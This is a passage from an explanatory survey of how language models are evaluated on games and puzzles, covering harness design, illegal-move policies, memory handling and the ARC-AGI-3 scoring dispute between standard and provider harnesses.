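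The last column shows that having all the evidence helped GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max by only a few points and slightly hurt the other two. If poor questions were the main problem, all four should have improved a lot. The researchers describe GPT-5.4's play as aggressive, meaning quick but less reliable, but it still fails 45% of games when given every answer, so stopping too soon can't explain most of its failures. The comparison isn't perfect, because the full list contains a lot of redundant information that may distract a model. A short list of well-chosen answers might have helped more.

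The models were bad at telling which information they needed. When asked to discard unnecessary answers from the full list, they discarded between 62% and 83% on average. When they tried to solve the games with the remaining answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 71% to 49% and DeepSeek's from 42% to 18%.

Each extra turn also gives the model another chance to break the required format. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of turns once but made 316 format errors. If that count covers all 2,370 instances, these errors caused about half of its failures. In games of seven turns, one badly formatted reply in 50 would produce about that many errors.

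#### Three kinds of inference

The benchmark tests deduction, induction (inferring a rule from examples) and abduction (finding the most plausible explanation). The researchers say that all the models did best at deduction, which they attribute to training on mathematics and code. Their results do show an advantage for deduction on sequences, trees and graphs. GPT-5.4, for instance, solved 81% of deductive games with sequences but only 32% of abductive ones. On sets, however, three of the four models with published results did better at induction than deduction.

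Ambiguity could explain part of the gap. Several rules may fit the same examples, and a model fails if it submits a rule that fits everything it has seen but isn't the one the game's designer intended. This isn't necessarily unfair, because the model could have asked more questions, but it may have failed because it stopped testing too early rather than because it reasoned badly from the examples.

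### Recovering from a mistake

The false answer in the 474-game benchmark lowered the four models' scores by between 5 and 17 percentage points, even though the environment flagged the error one turn later. The researchers conclude that models often fail to update their reasoning when the evidence changes. Some of the drop may simply come from models that submit right after the false answer, since they are unlikely to see the correction.

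In most games, no one tells the player when it has made a mistake. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a version of the board game Turing Machine. The player looks for a three-digit code by testing proposals against four to six checkers. Each checker applies one hidden rule, such as "the second digit equals the third", and returns only a pass or a fail. In each round, the player proposes a code, uses up to three checkers, and then either submits a final answer or continues. In the harder "Nightmare" mode, the game secretly swaps the checkers' results, so the player also has to work out which checker each result comes from.

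The best model in the normal mode, o4-mini, won 81.5% of 270 games. The best in Nightmare mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 8 of 45 (17.8%). Five people who had never played before averaged 96% in the normal mode and 94% in Nightmare mode. Their Nightmare wins took 38 turns on average, compared with 12 to 21 for the models, so the models may have committed too early. But the models won far fewer games, and those may have been the quick ones. All these models date from 2025, so the gap may be much smaller now.

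To study recovery from errors, Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the players' written reasoning in the normal mode and compare each conclusion about a checker with the checker's true rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to correct its first wrong conclusion about a checker 92% of the time, and o4-mini failed 53% of the time. Gemini won 13% of games in which it left an error uncorrected and 95% of games in which it made no errors or corrected them. o4-mini won 32% and 88%, respectively.

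These results fit the idea that feedback does little to help a player who doesn't recognise a mistake, but they probably overstate the problem. In 72% of Gemini's cases, the model never wrote another conclusion about that checker, so it may have revised the earlier one without writing the change down. Harder games probably also produce both more errors and more losses.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model that was wrong in one round had a 65–70% chance of being wrong in the next, and that this rose to nearly 100% by the fifth round. They take this as a sign that models become trapped in their errors, but the same pattern would appear if some errors were harder to fix than others. The model would fix the easy ones in the first few rounds, so the errors left by the fifth would mostly be ones it was never going to fix.

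### What the extra turns are worth

In the 474-game benchmark, replacing the questions with a complete set of answers made little difference. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed the questions without supplying any answers. It used 46 situation puzzles, which describe a strange event and ask for the hidden explanation. The player has 20 rounds in which to ask yes-or-no questions or propose a solution, and a wrong solution uses up only one round. Another language model, which is given the explanation, acts as judge.

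Without questions, all six models scored 0%, partly because the researchers had chosen puzzles that a player couldn't solve from the story alone. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-Max 4.3%. More rounds mainly helped the models that were already doing well. Gemini 3 Flash had solved only 17.4% with five rounds, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 stayed low throughout. Extra rounds help little if a model can't use the replies to improve its guesses.

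Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim about mathematics, concluding that repeated attempts underestimate what models can do. They gave the models 52 hard problems and let them check individual steps with the judge, which had a worked solution. For comparison, the models made independent single-reply attempts at the same problems, using roughly the same number of tokens in total, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. These scores were about 20% to 50% lower than with the judge.

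The interactive condition changes the number of turns and also gives the model information about the solution, which it never receives in the independent attempts. In principle, 20 yes-or-no replies from the judge are enough to pick out one number from about a million without solving anything. The token budget was also so small that Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 76.9% with the judge, got only one independent attempt. At least some of the improvement therefore comes from the judge's help. A fairer control would give the model a set of useful questions with the judge's replies already attached, following the approach of the single-turn Mastermind puzzles. The difference between that score and the interactive one would show how well the model chooses its own questions.

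## Showing the board, reading the move and handling illegal moves

The harness is the software that connects a model to a game. Its builder decides how to show the board, which replies to count as moves and how to handle illegal moves. These choices can change a model's score even if the model plays no better or worse.

### The loop in code

KORGym's builders gave every game the same three functions. In simplified form, an episode runs like this:

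```
game = generate(seed)
while not game.over:
    prompt = print_board(game)
    reply = model(prompt)
    game = verify(game, reply)
print(game.score)
```

In *KORGym*, `generate` creates the starting position from a seed, and `print_board` draws the position and writes the prompt. The harness sends the prompt to the model and passes the reply to `verify`, which updates the game and computes the score. Single-turn games go through this loop once and use seeds 1 to 50, so every model gets the same 50 instances.

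Guertler and colleagues kept TextArena's loop close to Gym's:

```
env.reset(num_players=2)
done = False
while not done:
    player, observation = env.get_observation()
    action = agents[player](observation)
    done, info = env.step(action)
rewards = env.close()
```

TextArena's environment also reports whose turn it is, so the same loop can run a solo puzzle or a multiplayer game. Its `close` function returns the rewards at the end, whereas Gym's `step` returns one after every move. TextArena also has Gym's wrappers, layers of code around an environment that alter its inputs or outputs. A tester can use a wrapper to change how the board looks without touching the rules. In KORGym, the tester would edit the game's `print_board` function.

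In both loops, a single line calls `verify` or `step`, which has to find the move in the model's reply, check it against the rules, apply it and deal with any failure.

### What a chat API makes possible and what it hides

Benchmarks usually call the model through a chat API, a web service that receives a list of messages and returns the next one, so testers can use any hosted model without having a copy of it. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a harness that reaches more than a hundred providers through one interface. AgentBench works with any model on a server that answers web requests. Some of the older models it tested could only continue a text, so Liu and colleagues put the speaker's label before each message and ended the prompt with the model's own label.

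Testers have less control over a hosted model than over a local copy. They can't always choose the temperature, for example, which sets how randomly the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). Liu and colleagues set it to 0, so that the model would always pick the most likely token and others could reproduce their results. *LLM CHESS* used 0.3 for most models but had to make exceptions. A company can also change a model without changing its name. Liu and colleagues specify a dated version of GPT-4 but not of Claude 2, which makes the Claude 2 result harder to reproduce.

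If a model's developer hides its reasoning, testers can't see whether a bad move came from misreading the board or from a poor plan. Most chat APIs also don't report how likely the model was to play some other move. Researchers who need that information usually run open models on their own machines.

### Showing the board

Chess programs commonly use Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), in which `r3k2r` describes a row with a rook, three empty squares, a king, two empty squares and a rook. As a grid, the same row is `r . . . k . . r`. The grid makes it easier to see which column the king is in, but it leaves out whose turn it is and whether either side may still castle, which FEN records.

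A list of the moves so far records the game's history, but the player has to replay it to find the current position. Prose can explain plans, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it as ambiguous and likely to lose detail.

A grid that looks regular to a person may be split irregularly into tokens, the units of text a model reads. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compares FEN, FEN with added spaces, and a grid. All three gave similar results at first with a Qwen2.5 model, but the researchers chose the grid because the model's tokenizer can merge neighbouring FEN characters, such as `PPP`, into one token. Late in training, they found a similar flaw in the grid. An empty square at the end of a row shared a token with the line break, but a pawn there did not. Adding a space before each line break fixes this. The paper doesn't measure whether either problem made the model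 play worse.

In *LLM CHESS*, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting did 15% better with a board of ordinary letters than with one of chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN. The main tests used 30 games per model. If these comparisons also used 30, the 6.7% difference is only two games, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

A tester can first check whether a model can read the board, as Li and colleagues did in Minesweeper. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Doubao model identified most of the pieces correctly from FEN but still had a lot of room to improve as players, so showing them the board more clearly would probably not have helped much.

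### Reading the move

A free-text reply gives the model room to reason, but the harness must then find the move in it. *ChessArena* first looks for a move written as two squares, such as `g1f3`, and then for one in standard chess notation, such as `Nf3`, so that good moves aren't rejected for their notation. But a lenient parser (the code that extracts the move) can also pick the wrong move. If a model writes, "e2e4 loses my bishop, so I play d2d4," a parser that takes the first move it finds will play e2e4. Standard notation can also be ambiguous, because "e4" can mean either a square or a pawn move. Asking for the final move on a separate line avoids most of these errors.

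JSON gives the move its own field. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues ask for the reasoning first and the action second, so that the model doesn't choose a move and then invent a reason for it. This order also lets ordinary models reason before they choose a move, which they can't do in gg-bench because their replies must contain only a number.

Their sample prompt for Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game, contains conflicting instructions. The first is to reply only with 0 or 1, and another a few lines later is to reply only in JSON. No reply can follow both, although the harness also searches replies for text patterns and may still find the answer. The JSON template has single quotation marks, which standard JSON doesn't allow. AgentBench's card game has the same flaw, and its prompt also includes an instruction to choose a target "from [0,3]", which could mean any position from 0 to 3 or only 0 and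 3.

With function calls, the tester defines each type of move as a function, and the model fills in its arguments. *LLM CHESS* offers three functions, which show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The harness doesn't have to search through prose for the move, but the model has to be able to use functions, and in *LLM CHESS* it has to call one to see the board. A model that plays chess well may still lose because it uses the functions badly.

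### Listing the legal moves

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives models the current state, the relevant history and a list of legal moves. With such a list, a model can play chess without knowing how a knight moves. Providing the list is reasonable in a test of planning, but it hides failures to apply the rules. A list would probably have prevented most of the illegal moves that Pleiss and colleagues found in scattered chess positions.

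Giving a model a list of legal moves can make a large difference to its score. When *LLM CHESS* removed the function that lists legal moves, Grok 3 Mini did almost 30% worse and o4-mini almost 10% worse, both at low reasoning settings. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that models trained on chess made no meaningful progress without the list. Two chess scores are therefore hard to compare if only one of the tests provided the legal moves.

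### When a move is illegal

When a model makes an illegal move, the harness can let it try again, skip its turn or end the game. Yao and colleagues allow up to ten retries before the model loses. *LLM CHESS* allows three attempts to choose a valid action and ten exchanges to make a move, and the model loses if it exceeds either limit. In AgentBench's card game, the model loses after five failed attempts, while the database task allows no retry. Skipping a turn works well in Sokoban, where a player who walks into a wall stays put, but in a two-player game it gives the opponent a free move.

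Suppose two models play games in which each makes 20 moves. Model A gives an illegal move in 5% of its replies and wins 60% of the games it finishes. Model B gives an illegal move in 0.5% of its replies and wins 40% of the games it finishes. If any illegal move loses the game, A finishes 36% of its games (0.95^20) and wins 22% overall, while B finishes 90% and wins 36%. If each move allows one retry, A forfeits only after two illegal replies in a row, so it finishes 95% of its games and wins 57% overall, compared with 40% for B.

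| Policy | Model A wins | Model B wins |
|---|---|---|
| An illegal move loses the game | 22% | 36% |
| One retry per move | 57% | 40% |

B ranks higher under the first policy and A under the second, although neither plays any differently.

The same reversal appears in the *LLM CHESS* games against a random opponent, where a draw counts as half a win.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
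| Wins | 7 | 3 |
| Draws | 5 | 16 |
| Losses from failing to follow instructions | 18 | 11 |
| Score over all games | 32% | 37% |
| Score without those losses | 79% | 58% |

The last row covers only 12 of DeepSeek-R1's games, and the errors may have happened more often in games that were going badly, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 was the better chess player. But the ranking does depend on how the tester treats these errors, which ended an average of 24.4% of games for reasoning models and 71.9% for the others. These averages appear to leave out more than ten models that scored zero, often because of the same errors.

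#### Whether a retry helps

The calculation for models A and B assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be legal as the first. Most harnesses add the rejected move and an error message to the conversation before asking again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested what this does to eight small models in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. The study measures the effect of the record as

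G = log P(failed move before the record) − log P(failed move after the record)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the move. A positive G means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the move. The average was −1.38 per token, which corresponds to each token of the failed move becoming about four times as likely. A neutral message, "Move received", had almost the same effect, so the cause seems to be the presence of the move in the text. The effect was clear in four of the eight models, while Llama-3.2-1B did the opposite. It also appeared only for illegal moves, and not for legal moves that lose.

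That average probably overstates the harm in real games. Gumaan produced the failed moves by altering correct ones or choosing at random, so the models would never have played many of them. When a model had been about to play the failed move, the record did make that move less likely, but the models still repeated 38% of these moves when they always took the most likely token.

Telling the models not to repeat the move made no difference. Deleting the failed attempt and asking again led to the most repetition, which makes sense because a model at temperature 0 normally gives the same reply to the same prompt. Describing the mistake without naming the move, for example by saying that the chosen column was already full, worked better and removed most of the effect on average, but not for every model. Blocking the exact move stopped repeats, but the models could still choose a different illegal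 move.

The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently, though they can still get stuck. Gumaan cites XiangqiBench, a 2026 test of frontier models on Chinese chess. Under one set of rules, one call in three was a rejected move when the model failed a trial, compared with roughly one in 15 when it succeeded. Harder positions in the failed trials could also explain that gap.

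### AgentBench: eight environments through one chat format

AgentBench uses the same chat format for all eight environments, but they differ in what counts as a valid reply. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in 2023. Three environments involve code: giving commands to a Linux computer, querying a database and searching a knowledge graph, which is a large network of facts. Two more involve shopping online and browsing websites. Liu and colleagues class only the other three as games:

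- In the card game, Aquawar, each side has four fish with different abilities. The model chooses a fish, an attack and a target, and in half of the tests it also has to guess the identities of the opponent's fish.
- The lateral thinking puzzles are situation puzzles like those of Yue and colleagues. GPT-3.5 acts as host, and the score is the share of the story's key points that the model finds.
- The household tasks come from ALFWorld, and each sets a goal such as putting a pan on the dining table.

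The model writes a thought and an action in each reply, usually after seeing a worked example. The table shows GPT-4's score, the average score of all models and how their episodes ended. "Finished" means the episode ended normally, even if the model failed the task. "Out of turns" includes episodes in which the model kept repeating itself.

| Environment | Test problems | GPT-4 | Average | Finished | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns |
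|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 144 | 42.4 | 10.8 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 300 | 32.0 | 13.0 | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | 58.8 | 13.9 | 30.1% | 0% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 20 | 74.5 | 12.0 | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Lateral thinking | 50 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 14.0% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Household tasks | 50 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 13.1% | 0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
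| Web shopping | 200 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 177 | 29.0 | 11.6 | 56.6% | 0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The few remaining episodes ended because the conversation became too long for the model.

Running out of turns was the most common failure overall, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. That is less convincing for the lateral thinking puzzles, where a player who doesn't solve the puzzle will normally use up all the turns. In the household tasks, 64% of episodes ended because the model gave a command that wasn't allowed, and those episodes may reveal little about whether it could have planned the task. Liu and colleagues attribute the format errors in the card game to its long rules, but the unclear template may also have contributed.

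#### How the tasks count towards the total

Liu and colleagues divide a model's score in each environment by the average score of the 27 models, and then take the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (model's score / average score)

An average model therefore scores 1. GPT-4 gets 74.5 / 12.0 = 6.2 for the card game, 61.1 / 30.7 = 2.0 for web shopping, and 4.01 overall. This scaling prevents environments with high scores from dominating the total, but it gives the hardest ones a lot of influence. One point in the lateral thinking puzzles counts almost nine times as much as one in web shopping. The three games make up 53% of GPT-4's total, and the card game makes up 19% with only 20 test problems.

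The weights are fixed so that later models can be scored on the same scale, but this means they still reflect the problems models had with the interface in 2023. If most models failed an environment because of its format, its average score was low, and each point in it now counts for more.

#### The function-calling edition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, rebuilt five of the environments with function calls and named the result AgentBench-FC. They kept the operating system, database, knowledge graph, web shopping and household tasks, and dropped the card game, the lateral thinking puzzles and web browsing. Only the household environment, which the paper describes as a text adventure game, remains from the games group.

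In this edition, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 73.6% of the household tasks, GPT-5 65.4% and GPT-4o 28.3%. The way models give commands had changed since the original, so GPT-4's score of 78% there doesn't show that the later models were worse. The small model Qwen2.5-7B couldn't produce valid function calls in the household tasks until it received a worked example. In the knowledge graph task, Zhang and colleagues gave an example to the hosted models but not to the ones they had trained, so even scores in the same column can come from different prompts.

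## What the model remembers between turns

A language model behind a chat API has access to earlier turns only if the harness or the provider's service includes them in the prompt. The harness can resend the whole conversation each turn in a short game, but in a long one the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. A few AgentBench episodes ended for this reason. To continue the game past this point, the harness has to leave something out, and what it leaves out can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

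### Truncation, retained reasoning and compaction

On each turn, a reasoning model receives an observation (o), thinks in private (r) and sends a visible reply with its move (m), sometimes with a short note. By turn 4, the prompt could contain any of the following:

```
Moves and boards     o1 m1  o2 m2  o3 m3  o4
Rolling truncation          o2 m2  o3 m3  o4
Retained reasoning   o1 r1 m1  o2 r2 m2  o3 r3 m3  o4
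Compaction           [summary of turns 1 and 2]  o3 r3 m3  o4
```

The first version leaves out the model's private reasoning. Suppose stepping on a blue square rotates a wall. On turn 2 the model works this out, plans to step on the square twice more and then go left, and replies only "up". On turn 3 its input shows that it went up but not why, so it has to work out the rule again from the boards.

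Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages whenever the conversation passes a set length. The model then loses its earliest observations, which are often the ones it learned the rules from.

With retained reasoning, the model's context includes its reasoning from earlier turns. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so the harness can't copy it. Instead, the company's service stores the reasoning, and the harness sends a reference to the previous reply. Including this reasoning fills the context window sooner.

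Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary can state a rule such as "blue square rotates the wall" in five words, while the boards that revealed it may take thousands of tokens. But a bad summary can omit the rule or include a false one.

A model can keep some information between turns itself by writing notes in its visible replies. Under rolling truncation, it has to copy those notes into a newer reply before the one that contains them drops out of the context.

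### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so forgetting an early lesson makes the later levels harder.

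Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send to the companies' servers. It keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

The metric is relative human action efficiency (RHAE). For each level, let a be the number of actions the model took and h the median number among the people who completed that level. Then

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

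A level the model doesn't complete scores 0. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the total score is the mean over all games. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing some levels very fast can make up for finishing others slowly, but not for leaving levels unfinished.

If a model matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%.

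Only actions count toward the score, so a model can think for any length of time without penalty. But a model that forgets the results of its experiments has to repeat them, and the extra actions lower its score. If people need 20 actions for a level and a forgetful model needs 40, the model scores 25% on that level. At 100 actions, five times the human figure, ARC Prize stops the model, which then scores zero on that level and any later ones.

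A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person achieves. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The human figure for each level counts only the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### Two settings that tripled a score

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on its semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find where they went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in summer 2026, set a record of 7.8%, but that was strangely low for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed.

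*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of Sol's confusion to the harness, based on a reading of some of its attempts. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see only about the last 42 boards, while a single level can take people 50 actions.

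OpenAI then ran Sol through its own Responses API with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It needed less reasoning per move because it could refer to its earlier reasoning instead of working out the game again on every turn.

A gain of 25 points is equivalent to going from zero to full marks on about six of the 25 games. OpenAI reports no repeated runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the fall in tokens is what one would expect if the model had been redoing earlier work. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so each one's contribution is unknown.

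#### Public and semi-private scores

The fair comparison between settings is Sol's 13.3% with its 38.3%, because both scores are on the public set. Its 7.8% comes from different games, in the semi-private set, so the settings didn't raise its score fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two models were probably playing different games. The article describes the 30.2% as four times the previous record, which fits the semi-private record of 7.8%.

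It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize states in its testing policy that they are harder. Sol did better on the public games under the same harness, but one model's result isn't enough to show which set is harder.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also uses the company's own tools for managing long conversations, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort:

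| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

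The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 81 points at low effort. The adapter also cost less in every comparison.

In the bottom two rows, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort when using the standard harness. Without private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of that thinking may have moved into private reasoning, which the harness discards. If "none" does turn off private reasoning, the adapter had no private reasoning to retain in that row, yet it still raised the score by more than 60 points. In that case, most of the gain must come from compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses.

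Astra's visible notes used a compact notation that it devised for each game, with entries such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` for a sequence of planned changes. They also recorded which coordinates operated each control. These notes were enough for Astra to score 62.7%.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference between Astra's two scores to the harness. The harness does explain that difference, but it can't explain the whole 99.9%, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%. Sol's score was on the public games, but ARC Prize looks for scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other, so much of a gap of more than 60 points must come from the model.

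#### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize argues that a common, minimal harness lets readers compare models from different companies, and that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The prompt tells the model that its entire reply will be carried to the next turn, so a model can save its plan by writing it down. GPT-5.6 Sol left only brief notes. Failing to record what it will need later is a weakness in a model, and a harness that saved that information for the model would hide it.

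OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A test without that reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for, and its results are a poor guide to what most users will get. The human baseline also supports OpenAI's position, because the people who set it had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so keeping a model's reasoning makes its test more like theirs.

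Models can be tested on unequal terms even when they share a harness. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already had.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general API settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels.

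Scores sometimes appear without their harness labels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but doesn't name the harness in that sentence.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the latest results, from December 4, and the gap remains. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to show much about which model is better. The standard-harness scores still separate the models, but partly because some models take better notes than others.

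### Harnesses built for the benchmark

Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom harnesses is based partly on an early experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that performance on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the original three, so the harness worked on one new game and failed on the other. The result is better evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that models could read the grid and use the controls well enough to win.

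Later harnesses store memory in a different form. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program. The harness tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model uses the program to plan. A rule stored as code isn't lost as the conversation grows, and a wrong prediction shows that the rule needs fixing. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues ran Sol at one effort setting, then used a higher setting to replay any game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Keeping the better result can only raise the average, but it can't explain most of the gain over 38.3%.

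Faisal describes another approach, a harness by Alexis Fox and co-authors that keeps the complete history outside the context window and lets the model search it with code. Their work won first place in the competition's paper track. ARC Prize gave Astra a similar workspace in a separate experiment. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers didn't have those tools.

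### lmgame-Bench: switching the aids on and off

OpenAI and ARC Prize both changed several things at once, but *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests two kinds of help, perception and memory, each alone and then together. The suite uses six video games: Super Mario Bros, Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, 2048 and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. Thirteen models played them through a Gym-style interface.

The perception module replaces the screenshot with text. For the four grid games, it reads the position from the game's code and lists it as coordinates, such as a box at (2, 3). For Mario and Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 describes the screen. The memory module supplies the most recent positions and moves, along with lessons that o3 writes from earlier mistakes.

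The share of runs that beat random play was 60% without this help, for the models that can read images, and 86.7% with it. The table shows average scores over three runs in Sokoban and in 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles and merges equal ones. Random play scores 0 in Sokoban and 100.4 in 2048.

| Model | Sokoban: no help | Memory | Perception | Both | 2048: no help | Memory | Perception | Both |
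|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

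In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini planned much better when they did not have to read a picture, and memory alone did not help them. In 2048, memory helped the three weakest models most, but it only raised them to about the level of random play. Without memory they scored far below that level, possibly because they kept repeating a move that no longer changed the board, which a record of past moves would reveal.

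The researchers conclude that the aids make differences between models clearer. That holds for Sokoban, where nearly every model had scored 0 without them. But an aid that makes up for a weakness also removes that weakness from the comparison, and in 2048 the gap between the best and worst of these six models shrank from 76 points to 15 with the aids.

When a weak model plays with o3's advice, its score partly reflects o3's ability, and o3 itself ranked first or tied for first in five of the six games when using the aids. Having each model write its own lessons would show how much of the gain comes from having a memory and how much from getting advice from a stronger model.

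#### Prompts and contamination

Rewording the prompt can also change a score by more than it usually varies between runs, even when experienced people wrote every version. To reduce this effect, the researchers used DSPy, a tool that rewrites a prompt, tests it in play and keeps changes that earn more points. In the game 2048, this reduced the score differences between starting prompts by 34% to 64%. They chose the prompt with the best average score across their target models, which is reasonable, but later models will play with a prompt tuned to earlier ones.

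lmgame-Bench checked for contamination in Super Mario Bros by shuffling frames from the first level and asking models to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but these weren't consistently the better players. In Ace Attorney, it measured how closely the models' output resembled fan transcripts, and models with closer matches tended to score higher. It then masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason step by step. The correlation disappeared, which suggests that memory of the script had been helping, although the new instructions may have changed the models' play in other ways.

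The other four games were not tested because they have too many possible positions for much overlap with training data. Memorised strategy could still help in these games, as it could with fresh chess positions.

#### What the games have in common with other tests

The researchers then compared eight models' rankings on five of the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. They left out Mario because its scores vary too much. Rankings on Sokoban correlated with those on mathematics and coding benchmarks, Tetris and 2048 with pattern puzzles, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with a language test.

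These pairings are plausible, but the sample is almost as small as AI GameStore's. With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, so about five would reach that threshold even if the games and benchmarks were unrelated.

*LMGAME-BENCH* also tries to predict how models rank in each game from five abilities: language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlate with the real results at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Each prediction fits six numbers (one per ability plus a constant) to only eight models, so a close match is weak evidence that the abilities explain the ranking. The paper also names mathematics and coding as the main drivers of 2048 rankings, although its fitted weight for coding in that game is zero.

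### What a report has to state

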